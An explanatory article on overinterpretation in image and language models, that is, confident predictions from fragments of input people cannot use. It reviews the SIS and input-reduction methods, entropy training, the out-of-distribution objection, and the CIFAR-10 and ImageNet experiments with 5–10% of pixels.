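# Overinterpretation in pre-trained language models: confident predictions without salient evidence, and whether whole-word masking and ensembling reduce it

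## What overinterpretation means

Overinterpretation occurs when a machine-learning model makes a high-confidence decision from parts of its input that carry no meaning for a person doing the same task. For example, an image classifier may name an animal from a scatter of background pixels, or a search tool may find the right code from a few leftover letters of the query. This failure is easy to miss because the answer is often correct, and standard tests count correct answers without checking what evidence the model used.

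*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "overinterpretation" for image classifiers. By its definition, a classifier overinterprets when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions of an image that contain no semantically salient features. A salient feature is a part of the input that a person would recognise as evidence for the answer, such as a cat's ears. The paper's opening example is a cancer classifier that scored well on test images but based its decisions on rulers. Dermatologists had put a ruler in the picture when they already suspected cancer, so the ruler predicted the diagnosis.

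Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, extended the idea to language models that work with program code. They define a model as overinterpreting if it either decides confidently without salient features or predicts from an irrelevant link between the decision and the dataset. As an example of the second case, they cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

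### Where the two parts come apart

A model can meet the first part of this definition without anyone having shown that it meets the second. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a reading-comprehension model a short passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they cut the question to the single word "did" and kept the whole passage, the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. No person could tell from "did" what the question was. Feng and colleagues attributed the result to the general overconfidence of neural networks. Carter and colleagues point out that Feng's team did not analyse whether the leftover words reflect a statistical pattern in the dataset.

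*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the reverse case. An image classifier recognised horses largely by a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. Cutting the tag out weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The second part of the definition fits, because the link between tag and horse is an accident of how the pictures were collected. The first part fits badly, because anyone can see the tag, and a person who had gone through the pictures could also have used it to identify horses.

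Carter and colleagues distinguish source tags from overinterpretation because people can interpret the tags, whereas the pixel patterns in their own experiments look like noise. By that standard, their ruler is also an awkward example of overinterpretation, since people can easily recognize a ruler. "No salient features" seems to have a strict meaning (nothing a person can make sense of) and a loose one (nothing that properly bears on the task). The experiments on language models mostly target the strict meaning, while the ruler and the snow illustrate only the loose one.

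*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) offers more exact terms for the loose reading. For any task, some input features are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between the answer and any other feature is spurious, however strong it is, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. Relevance depends on the task, so water in the background is a spurious cue when birds are to be sorted into landbirds and waterbirds by their bodies, but a relevant feature when they are to be sorted by habitat. In these terms, the second part of Li and colleagues' definition describes a shortcut, which is an older and broader idea than overinterpretation. The word "overinterpretation" adds a claim about confidence and a claim about people.

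### Three conditions

The idea becomes testable once it is split into three conditions, each of which needs its own measurement.

**The model is confident.** Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own prediction. Carter and colleagues write the condition as f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the input with everything outside a subset S masked, f is the model's probability for the class, and τ is a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.99. A minimal subset that meets this condition is a sufficient input subset.

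**People cannot use the remaining input.** Only a test with people can establish this, and the result is a matter of degree. Carter and colleagues' participants classified 19.2% of heavily masked images correctly, far below their usual level but above the 10% expected from guessing. An input that looks useless may also contain real evidence. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All of them did better than chance, and GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions correctly. The models' written reasoning suggested that they often inferred the missing question. An informed person could do the same, so it would be wrong to call this overinterpretation.

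**The signal still predicts the answer on unseen test data.** This condition separates a real regularity in the dataset from a quirk of one trained network. The usual check is to train a new model on the reduced inputs alone and score it on reduced inputs from the test set. Carter and colleagues' working criterion requires that the signal generalise to test data and lack meaning for people. The one-word question about Tesla meets the first two conditions, but nobody has shown that it meets the third.

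Even an experiment that satisfies all three shows only that the meaningless part of the input is enough for a prediction. Given the whole input, the same model might also use the salient features, or rely mainly on them. To show that a model relies on a cue, researchers have to intervene on the cue in an otherwise complete input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they moved the source tag.

### Overfitting, adversarial examples and miscalibration

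Three better-known failures resemble overinterpretation closely enough to cause confusion.

A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does much worse on new ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) produced a pure case by randomly labeling the images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. One network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing. This gap between training and test accuracy reveals overfitting, but overinterpretation doesn't produce one, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same signal. Some researchers use the term "overfitting" more loosely. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, write that their horse classifier had "overfitted" its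 dataset, although its test accuracy was excellent.

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how to compute such changes quickly. In the standard illustration, repeated in *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a network labels a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change that people cannot see. Carter and colleagues note that an adversarial attack adds information to the image, whereas their method only removes pixels and leaves the rest unchanged.

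The contrast holds for the procedure but is weaker for the underlying cause. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, altered training images imperceptibly so that a standard network assigned each one to a different class, and then relabelled them with that class. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it did well on the original, correctly labelled test images. The alterations must therefore have carried features that predict the class and that people cannot see, which is very close to the third condition above. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out adversarial examples that use no such features and look more like blind spots of one particular network. Masking also does more than take pixels away, because a picture with most of its pixels blanked out is itself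 a strange input, unlike those the network was trained on.

Miscalibration concerns only the confidence figure. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe a model as calibrated if, for example, about 80 of every 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 are correct. They found that modern networks often fail this standard; one 110-layer image classifier was on average far more confident than accurate. A model can be overconfident while using the right features, and a perfectly calibrated model can still overinterpret. Suppose the cancer classifier predicts malignancy with confidence 0.95 for every photograph with a ruler, and 95 in 100 of those lesions are malignant. Its confidence is accurate, but it is still basing its predictions on the ruler.

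Recalibration therefore rescales a model's confidence without changing the features that produced the prediction. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) applied three standard recalibration methods to seven models that look for defects and security vulnerabilities in code. Calibration scores often improved, but confident mistakes remained among the predictions a user would accept. They suggest one possible reason is that a model may confidently classify a vulnerable function as safe because it superficially resembles safe code.

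### Why this is a question of robustness

A model that relies on a meaningless signal can answer correctly on test data but fail when the data change. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing near water, from correlations that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Training rewards correct labels however the model reaches them, so the model tends to use either kind of correlation when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features.

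A signal peculiar to one dataset can then mislead the model on the next. The cancer classifier would raise false alarms at a clinic that photographs every mole beside a ruler, and miss tumours at a clinic that never uses rulers. The original test set would not reveal either problem, because its photographs were taken the same way as the training photographs. Some signals that people cannot read may still hold in other datasets, but only a test on data from a different source can show which ones do.

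### Language models and the two code tasks

A pre-trained language model is a network that first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text or code and is later adapted to a particular task. It processes text as subword tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word such as "file" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "tokeniser" may become "token" and "iser". Code splits the same way, so an identifier (a name the programmer chose) such as "readNextLine" may become three or more tokens.

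There are two main ways to pre-train a language model. In left-to-right pre-training, which the GPT models use, the network predicts each token from those before it, and training maximizes the sum of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all tokens. In masked pre-training, which Google's BERT made standard, the network predicts hidden tokens from the context on both sides. Training then maximizes the sum of log p(xᵢ | x̃) over the hidden tokens only, where x̃ is the text with those tokens hidden. The masking rate is the share of tokens that are hidden, conventionally 15%. Ordinary left-to-right pre-training hides no tokens within the text, so it has no masking rate.

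Fine-tuning then trains the network further on labelled examples of one task, such as question-answer pairs, adjusting its existing weights.

In code search, a system takes a request in ordinary language and returns a ranked list of code snippets. A common measure of its performance is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct snippet, averaged over all queries. A perfect system scores 1. If the first correct snippets for three queries are in first, second and fourth place, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

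Code summarisation does the reverse, generating a sentence that describes a piece of code. BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, compares that sentence with a reference written by a person. It computes the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, takes their geometric mean, and multiplies it by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. If the reference is "returns the largest value in the list" and the output is "returns the largest value in list", the shares are 6/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their geometric mean is 0.80, and the penalty for the missing word lowers the score to about 0.67. "Finds the maximum element of an array" could describe the same function, but it would score zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

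MRR measures how high the right answer ranks, and BLEU measures how much the output's wording overlaps with the reference. Neither measures confidence, so a high score on masked input doesn't test the first of the three conditions.

### Three places to mask

Researchers test for overinterpretation by hiding part of the input and checking how the model's predictions change. With a pre-trained language model, they can hide input at three points, and the same masking rate means something different at each.

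Masking is part of how a model like BERT learns during pre-training, so varying the masking rate tests how much context a network needs to learn useful representations of language. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* and judged each rate by how well the model performed after fine-tuning. A model pre-trained on sentences with many masked words may still see every word when it performs its task, so a good score at a high pre-training rate is no evidence of overinterpretation.

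Fine-tuning a model on masked data and testing it on data masked the same way shows whether what remains of the dataset's inputs holds enough signal for some model to learn the task. This is the natural check on the third condition. It does not show what a model trained on complete inputs would use, because the new model could learn only from what was left.

Masking inputs only at test time shows whether a model trained on complete inputs keeps its prediction and its confidence when most of the input is removed. Feng and colleagues tested their reading-comprehension model this way. Retraining on masked inputs can give a very different result. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, a network trained on full images fell to about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing. A network of the same design trained on such fragments reached about 50%, so the fragments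 held signal that the first network could not use.

Li and colleagues do not distinguish between three uses of masking. They list masking rates under pre-training, describe training the models on masked datasets, and illustrate the effect with a query masked at search time. What their scores measure depends on which of these they did.

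## Text cut down to the words that keep a prediction

Two methods, published in 2018 and 2019, find how little of a text a trained model needs to keep its answer. Both were originally tested on recurrent networks, which transformers such as BERT have since replaced, so the original figures are out of date. The methods are still in use, and the main objection to them is still raised.

### Finding a sufficient input subset

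Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, proposed sufficient input subsets as a way to explain single decisions. (They are the same four researchers who later introduced the term "overinterpretation" for image classifiers.) Their procedure, SIS for short, has to run the model but never looks inside it. It takes an input x whose features are its words, a score f(x) for the decision in question, and a threshold τ that the full input reaches. It returns one or more subsets of the words, with no word in common, that should meet three criteria:

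- **Sufficiency.** Each subset S reaches the threshold alone: f(x_S) ≥ τ.
- **Minimality.** No smaller subset inside S also reaches τ.
- **Completeness.** Once all the subsets are masked, the remaining words no longer reach τ.

Checking every subset is out of the question, since even a 30-word sentence has more than a billion of them. The procedure is therefore greedy:

1. Mask each word in turn, run the model each time, and permanently mask the word whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat with the remaining words until none are left, and record the order.
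2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the words in reverse order, so that the last word masked comes back first. Stop when the score reaches τ. The restored words are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset and repeat both steps on the other words. Stop when those words together no longer reach τ.

The first step continues until the input is empty because the score can dip below τ and then recover. Stopping at the first dip would give a subset that is too large.

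For a 200-word review, the first pass takes 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 runs of the model. In general, finding k subsets among p words takes on the order of p²k runs, although many can run in parallel. The subsets are "minimal" only in the sense that no single word can be dropped from them, and a smaller subset made of other words may exist. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved that finding the smallest subset in a standard type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and even approximating its size is hard.

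The result also depends on what replaces a masked word. A network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and Carter and colleagues replaced masked words with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. In 10,000 trials, they compared this with substituting a random word. Neither raised or lowered the prediction on average, but predictions varied slightly less with the average embedding. Using zeros or a padding symbol, or deleting the word, changed predictions more, so these alternatives seem to carry information of their own. If the fully masked input already reaches τ, the procedure returns nothing, because the model would make that decision by default.

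### A sufficient full stop

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "waiter brought great soup." It adds up one weight per token and turns the sum z into a confidence that the review is positive, using the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weights are 0.2 for "waiter", 0.1 for "brought", 1.5 for "great", 0.4 for "soup" and 2.4 for the full stop, and a masked token adds nothing. The first step masks the tokens in order of weight, smallest first:

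| Tokens left | Sum | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| waiter, brought, great, soup, full stop | 4.6 | 0.990 |
| waiter, great, soup, full stop | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| great, soup, full stop | 4.3 | 0.987 |
| great, full stop | 3.9 | 0.980 |
| full stop | 2.4 | 0.917 |
| none | 0 | 0.500 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the full stop alone is enough to keep the prediction, so it becomes the first subset. The model's confidence on the four remaining words is 0.900, just above the threshold, so the search continues. Restoring "great", "soup" and "waiter" raises confidence only to 0.891, so "brought" is needed too, and the second subset contains all four words.

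A meaningless subset can be enough to keep a prediction even when the model also uses meaningful evidence. This classifier does use the salient word. If the review said "awful" instead of "great", and "awful" had a weight of −1.5, confidence would fall to 0.832 with the full stop still in place. Someone who saw only the first subset would miss this and conclude that the classifier judges restaurants by their punctuation. The weight on the full stop is still a real fault, and it is larger than the weight on any word.

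The finding also depends on the threshold. At 0.95 the full stop is no longer enough on its own, and the procedure returns a single subset, "great" plus the full stop. The classifier has not changed, but its only sufficient subset now includes the word a person would have picked.

### What the beer reviews showed

For their own test on text, Carter and colleagues used beer reviews from BeerAdvocate. A recurrent network predicted each reviewer's aroma rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the text of the review. They searched for sufficient subsets in reviews where the prediction was at least 0.85 (strongly positive) or at most 0.45 (strongly negative). The median subset contained 3.9% of the review's text, and the largest contained 17.3%. Most reviews had only one or two subsets.

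Most of the published examples make sense. Positive subsets include "smell amazing wonderful" and "grapefruit mango pineapple", and negative ones include "awful" and "vomit". A person could also guess the rating from these words, so a very short sufficient subset isn't by itself a sign of overinterpretation.

A comparison with human judgement was more worrying. For some reviews, an annotator had marked the sentences that described the aroma. When the network received only those sentences, its prediction often changed considerably, and in one case it fell by 0.30 from 0.93. The network was evidently using text that the annotator considered irrelevant, though that text could be general praise rather than noise. A second network, with a different design but similar accuracy, often needed only "delicious" or "very nice", which praise a beer without mentioning its smell. These words are non-salient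 only in the loose sense that they aren't properly relevant to the task.

The score in this experiment is the network's predicted rating of a beer's aroma, so 0.85 means a good aroma, not 85% confidence. The test shows which words are enough for a strong prediction but doesn't measure confidence.

### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues designed input reduction to test a common way of explaining models, which is to highlight the most important words. They defined the importance of a word as the confidence lost when it is deleted:

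g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

If a measure of word importance works, deleting the least important words should leave the ones that matter. The algorithm deletes the word with the lowest importance, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats for as long as the model keeps its original prediction. To save time, it estimates importance from the model's gradient, which takes one pass through the network instead of one per word. It also uses beam search, following up to five candidate deletions at each step, to find the shortest text that keeps the prediction.

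Input reduction differs from SIS in ways that affect what a result means. It deletes words instead of masking them, and it keeps the model's answer the same but sets no minimum confidence. In tasks with two inputs, it shortens only one. Feng's team reduced the questions in SQuAD (reading comprehension) and VQA (questions about pictures) and left the passage or picture unchanged. In SNLI, where a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither, they reduced the hypothesis.

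The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The Tesla question, cut to "did", is typical in length, but the model's gain in confidence was extreme. In an SNLI example, "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank to "dancing". The model still predicted "contradiction", but its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706.

To test whether people could use the reduced text, the team took 200 correctly answered examples per task and gave crowd workers either the original or the reduced version. Other workers saw the original beside two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random, and chose between the two shortened versions.

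| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages correct. The models' answers were right in every case, because the procedure keeps the prediction the same.

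In reading comprehension, people lost most of their ability to answer, and the surviving words looked nearly as arbitrary to them as a random selection. The SNLI result is less clear. People's unweighted average accuracy across the three classes was 47% on reduced inputs, well above the 33% expected from guessing, and they did almost as well on neutral pairs as they had before the reduction. Some of the one-word hypotheses probably still contained evidence, so not all of them qualify as overinterpretation in the strict sense.

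The fragments also carried over to other networks. Feng's team fed 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a network of a different design, and it gave the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, found that such fragments transferred between random seeds, architectures and training domains, with or without pre-training. Models did significantly better on them than on other queries of similar length. Longpre and colleagues called the pattern "perplexing". Random quirks of a single network can't easily explain it, and cues peculiar to one dataset don't fit well with the transfer between domains.

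### Training a model to be unsure

Feng's team blamed overconfidence, so their remedy was to teach the model to be unsure about reduced inputs. They ran input reduction on the whole training set, collected the fragments x̃, and fine-tuned the model to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary examples. In the second, H is entropy, which is highest when the model assigns every answer the same probability, and λ sets the weight of this term.

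Accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, going from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD, 85.71 to 85.72 on SNLI and 61.61 to 61.54 on VQA. When the team ran input reduction again, the average fragment had grown from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's scores on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. As a control, the team fine-tuned other models on randomly shortened inputs. This didn't lengthen the fragments, so the gain came from the particular fragments that input reduction had found.

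The remedy made the model less confident on fragments, as intended, but it's harder to say whether it changed how the model reads a complete question. Accuracy stayed the same, as one would expect if the model had learned nothing else. Longpre and colleagues also penalised overconfidence on fragments, and found that this improved neither generalisation nor robustness to adversarial examples. If the penalty had made models rely on meaningful cues instead of meaningless ones, at least one of these should have improved.

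### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

Nothing in SQuAD's training data resembles the one-word question "did", so the model never had a reason to learn low confidence on it, and its high confidence there may be weak evidence of how it handles normal questions. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) raised this problem for text, arguing that deleting words takes a sentence outside the model's training distribution and makes it hard to tell whether a word contributes to the prediction.

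In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) rejected the simple form of this objection, that we can't separate the effect of the missing words from the effect of the strange input, and then defended a stronger one. They replied to the simple form that for one particular trained model there is nothing to separate, because its output is just its response to the replaced words, and a model for which the fragment was ordinary input would be a different model.

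Their stronger argument is that people expect such a result to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on an input unlike anything in the data, the output depends largely on things like the random starting weights. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to rate the sentiment of single words, then explains each rating by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. The mask token never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the explanation compares a learned prediction with an arbitrary one.

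To test how much the unfamiliarity of fragments matters, Hase and colleagues added to each training example a copy with the same label and only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. They then searched both ordinary models and those trained on fragments for the subsets of tokens that best preserved confidence. On SNLI, the best subsets found by random search raised confidence by 1.5 points on average in ordinary BERT models but lowered it by 15.4 points in the models trained on fragments. The difference between the two kinds of model was much smaller on the other datasets.

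So SNLI inputs seem to shrink so easily partly because of unfamiliarity, though the effect doesn't hold for every dataset. The test doesn't settle Feng's SQuAD result, because in the question-answering datasets Hase's team always kept the question and cut the passage, while Feng's team did the reverse.

Feng's team trained models to be unsure about fragments, whereas Hase's team trained them to give fragments the original label. Both schemes reduced accuracy on complete inputs little or not at all. Apparently a model's confidence on fragments can change a lot without much change in how well it does its ordinary task, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other.

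Even if the objection is right, the model is still confident about "did", and a deployed system that received a garbled question would be too. That is a fault, and entropy training is a reasonable response to it. The objection undermines the further inference that, because this fragment is enough to keep the prediction, it is also what the model uses when given the whole question.

### Attempts to repair the test

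An obvious repair is to fill the gaps with plausible text. *Input marginalization* averages the model's predictions over words likely to appear in the gap. But when Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens, it regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did. Using BERT's mask token, or stopping the network from attending to the removed words, worked better. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) had more success using a second language model to rewrite the chosen words. For an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma, these edits resembled normal text, whereas erased or masked text often did not. But fluent new words add evidence of their own, so the test no longer isolates the words that were kept.

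Bassan and colleagues distinguish three standards for calling a subset of the input sufficient. The subset must preserve the prediction when one fixed filler replaces the rest of the input, with high probability when random values replace it, or under every possible replacement within some range. SIS uses the first standard. When they ran SIS on BERT, the subsets contained 22.57% of the text for IMDB film reviews and 12.74% for SNLI. With the mask token in all other positions, the prediction stayed the same in 97.89% of IMDB cases but only 49.29% of SNLI cases. SIS subsets always preserve the prediction under the filler used to find them, so the low SNLI figure is presumably due to testing with a different filler. If so, about half of the SNLI subsets were sufficient only with particular fillers.

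They then trained BERT to output a sufficient subset along with each prediction. When the mask token replaced the remaining words, 95.88% of the SNLI subsets now kept the prediction, but the subsets had grown to 39% of the input. Accuracy fell by less than one point. As with entropy training, the fragments were longer after the model had been trained on fragments.

Other researchers correct the model's outputs without changing its weights. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) showed that image and tabular classifiers give badly calibrated probabilities on partly masked inputs. Their method rescales confidence according to how much of the input is missing. Applied to text, it could lower the model's confidence on a fragment below the SIS threshold. It would not help with Feng's models, because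 rescaling never changes the top answer, and input reduction stops only when that answer changes.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied a related distortion, in which masking biases a model towards certain answers regardless of the remaining evidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, among other models and tasks, and reduced the bias by adding a simple linear correction to the outputs. They concluded that the bias is often superficial. However, their measure only compares how often each answer occurs with and without masking, and a correction can restore those frequencies without making individual predictions trustworthy.

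*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter standard, under which an explanation is valid only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input used to produce it. By this standard, neither SIS nor input reduction gives a valid explanation of an ordinarily trained model.

Large language models pose problems that the networks of 2018 didn't. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that removing words is an unreliable test for these models, because they may ignore the input and answer from what they learned in training. Such a model might well answer correctly how Tesla spent Astor's money without using the passage. It may also refuse to answer a strange text, or give different answers to the same prompt on different runs.

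*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports a search that cut prompts containing worked examples by 65.3% of their characters on average while keeping the content of the output the same. The cuts ranged from 38.4% for a run of Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for one of Llama-3.3-70B. If a person can still follow the shortened prompt, however, the cut is evidence of redundancy in the original, not of overinterpretation by the model.

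### Sufficiency and reliance

Even if a fragment is enough to keep a prediction, the model may not rely on it when given the full input. Researchers therefore often report sufficiency together with comprehensiveness, which measures how much confidence drops when they remove the chosen words from the full input. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two measures as a way to distinguish necessary evidence from nearly sufficient evidence, and cautions that the scores depend on how tokens are removed.

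Comprehensiveness can also mislead. In the restaurant example, removing the full stop lowers confidence by only 0.09, and removing all four words lowers it by 0.07. Each looks dispensable because the other is enough to sustain the prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such overdetermination is common in neural networks and lets researchers find several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. The paper recommends more targeted interventions and a control that runs the same analysis on a network with random weights. Swapping "great" for "awful" is one such intervention, and it revealed an influence that removing words had mostly hidden.

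One of Feng and colleagues' examples comes close to such a test. A passage states that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. The model still answered "Stanford University", with its confidence unchanged at about 0.9, although a person could no longer tell which team the question was about. The rest of the question was intact, so the objection that the input is unfamiliar is much weaker here than it is for "did". This first deletion is therefore better evidence about what the model relies on than the final fragment is. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be an even stronger test, because a model that used the team's name would have to change its answer.

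## Image classifiers that need 5% of the pixels

Feng and colleagues showed that a model can keep its prediction when a question is cut to one word, but they did not show that such fragments predict the answer on unseen data. Carter and colleagues, who named overinterpretation, tested this for images in a 2020 preprint, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2021. They masked 95% of every picture in a standard dataset, trained new networks on the remaining pixels, and lost almost no accuracy. They concluded that these pixels are a real statistical signal in the dataset. This conclusion is open to objection because they used a network that had seen the whole picture to select the pixels.

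### Choosing the pixels

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each 32 × 32 pixels. Carter and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on it: ResNet20 (0.27 million weights), ResNet18 (11.2 million) and VGG16 (14.7 million). For each picture, they ran the first step of SIS, with pixels in place of words. The last 5% of pixels that the search masked, about 51 of 1,024, became the picture's selected subset. They kept the original colours of these pixels and replaced all the others with the average value over the dataset.

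The search tracked the network's confidence in the class it had predicted for the full image, whether or not that prediction was correct. Tracking the true class would have revealed the correct label for images the network misclassified.

A selected subset has a fixed size, while a sufficient input subset grows only until the network's confidence reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, ResNet18's sufficient subsets averaged 2.5% of the image, so 5% is usually more than enough. On average, all three networks were slightly more confident about the selected 5% than about the full image.

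ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The main ImageNet network, Inception v3, takes pictures of 89,401 pixels, and an ordinary SIS search on a single picture would need about four billion runs of the network. The team therefore wrote a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, which ranks the remaining pixels by the network's gradient and masks 100 at each step. For ImageNet, they kept 10% of the pixels.

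### Five accuracy figures

The main results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 are:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | Full pictures | 95.17% |
| Full pictures | Selected 5% | 94.76% |
| Full pictures | Random 5% | 10.08% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 94.96% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.27% |

The 94.76% accuracy is largely a result of how the pixels are chosen. The search looks for pixels that preserve the network's prediction, so accuracy can hardly change if the search succeeds. The figure does show that such pixels exist for nearly every picture.

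The 10.08% accuracy shows that not just any 51 pixels will do. Random subsets still contain some useful information, since a network trained on them reached 51.27%.

The 94.96% carries the main argument. A confident answer from 51 pixels might be only a sign of miscalibration. But Carter and colleagues started a new network from fresh random weights and trained it on selected subsets alone, and it classified the selected subsets of unseen pictures almost perfectly by the standard of the full-picture network. Overconfidence in the first network can't explain the accuracy of the second. Recalibrating ResNet18 also changed little, raising the average sufficient subset from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture. (For VGG16 the average rose from 2.2% to 8.3%, but after recalibration only 23 test pictures still reached a confidence of 0.99.)

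A new network therefore scores about 44 points higher when trained on the selected pixels than when trained on the same number of random pixels. The leakage objection is about the source of this gain.

### What people could see

Four volunteers classified 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures at three levels of masking, starting with the heaviest. The networks had classified all 100 correctly with at least 0.99 confidence. The volunteers' average accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%, compared with about 94% for people shown unmasked pictures. Carter and colleagues suggest that people did better than chance at 5% because of colour, since a patch of blue can indicate an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

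Four people is a small sample, but the gap is so large that more volunteers would probably not close it. A bigger problem is that the search chose pixels to suit a particular network, and the volunteers had no practice on masked pictures, while each retrained network learned from 50,000. Without retraining, a second ResNet18 scored only 25.8% on subsets chosen for the first, not far above the volunteers. So people can't classify these fragments without training, but neither can most networks, and the study didn't test whether people could learn to.

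Because people did better with more pixels, the team used subset size as a rough gauge of how much meaning a subset holds. Pictures that the networks misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than pictures they classified correctly. This was true at every confidence threshold, both on the ordinary test set and on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions. The networks were less confident about the misclassified pictures, which should have made their subsets larger. Carter and colleagues infer that sparse, meaningless patterns may be causing errors.

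That is possible, but the result is only a correlation. When a network confidently classifies a dog as a cat, cat-like pixels must have outweighed the dog itself, and a small number of pixels that strong would also reach the threshold. Subset size also varies between predicted classes, so errors concentrated in classes with small subsets could explain some of the gap.

### ImageNet

The same comparisons on ImageNet come out differently. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first answer, and top-5 counts a picture as correct if the right class is among its five best guesses. For Inception v3 the figures are:

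| Trained on | Tested on | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | Full pictures | 77.21% | 93.53% |
| Full pictures | Selected 10% | 73.87% | 83.43% |
| Full pictures | Random 10% | 0.75% | 2.55% |
| Selected 10% | Selected 10% | 71.37% | 83.73% |
| Random 10% | Random 10% | 64.53% | 85.36% |

Retraining on selected pixels lowers top-1 accuracy by about six points, which Carter and colleagues present as a small loss. Retraining on random pixels lowers it by only about seven more and gives a better top-5 score, so most of the ImageNet result does not depend on which pixels are kept. A tenth of an ImageNet picture is about 8,900 pixels, more than eight times as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 picture, and a person might well recognise a photograph from that many scattered pixels. The team describes the selected subsets as indiscernible to people but ran its human test only on CIFAR-10.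 For ImageNet, it supports the claim only with example pictures.

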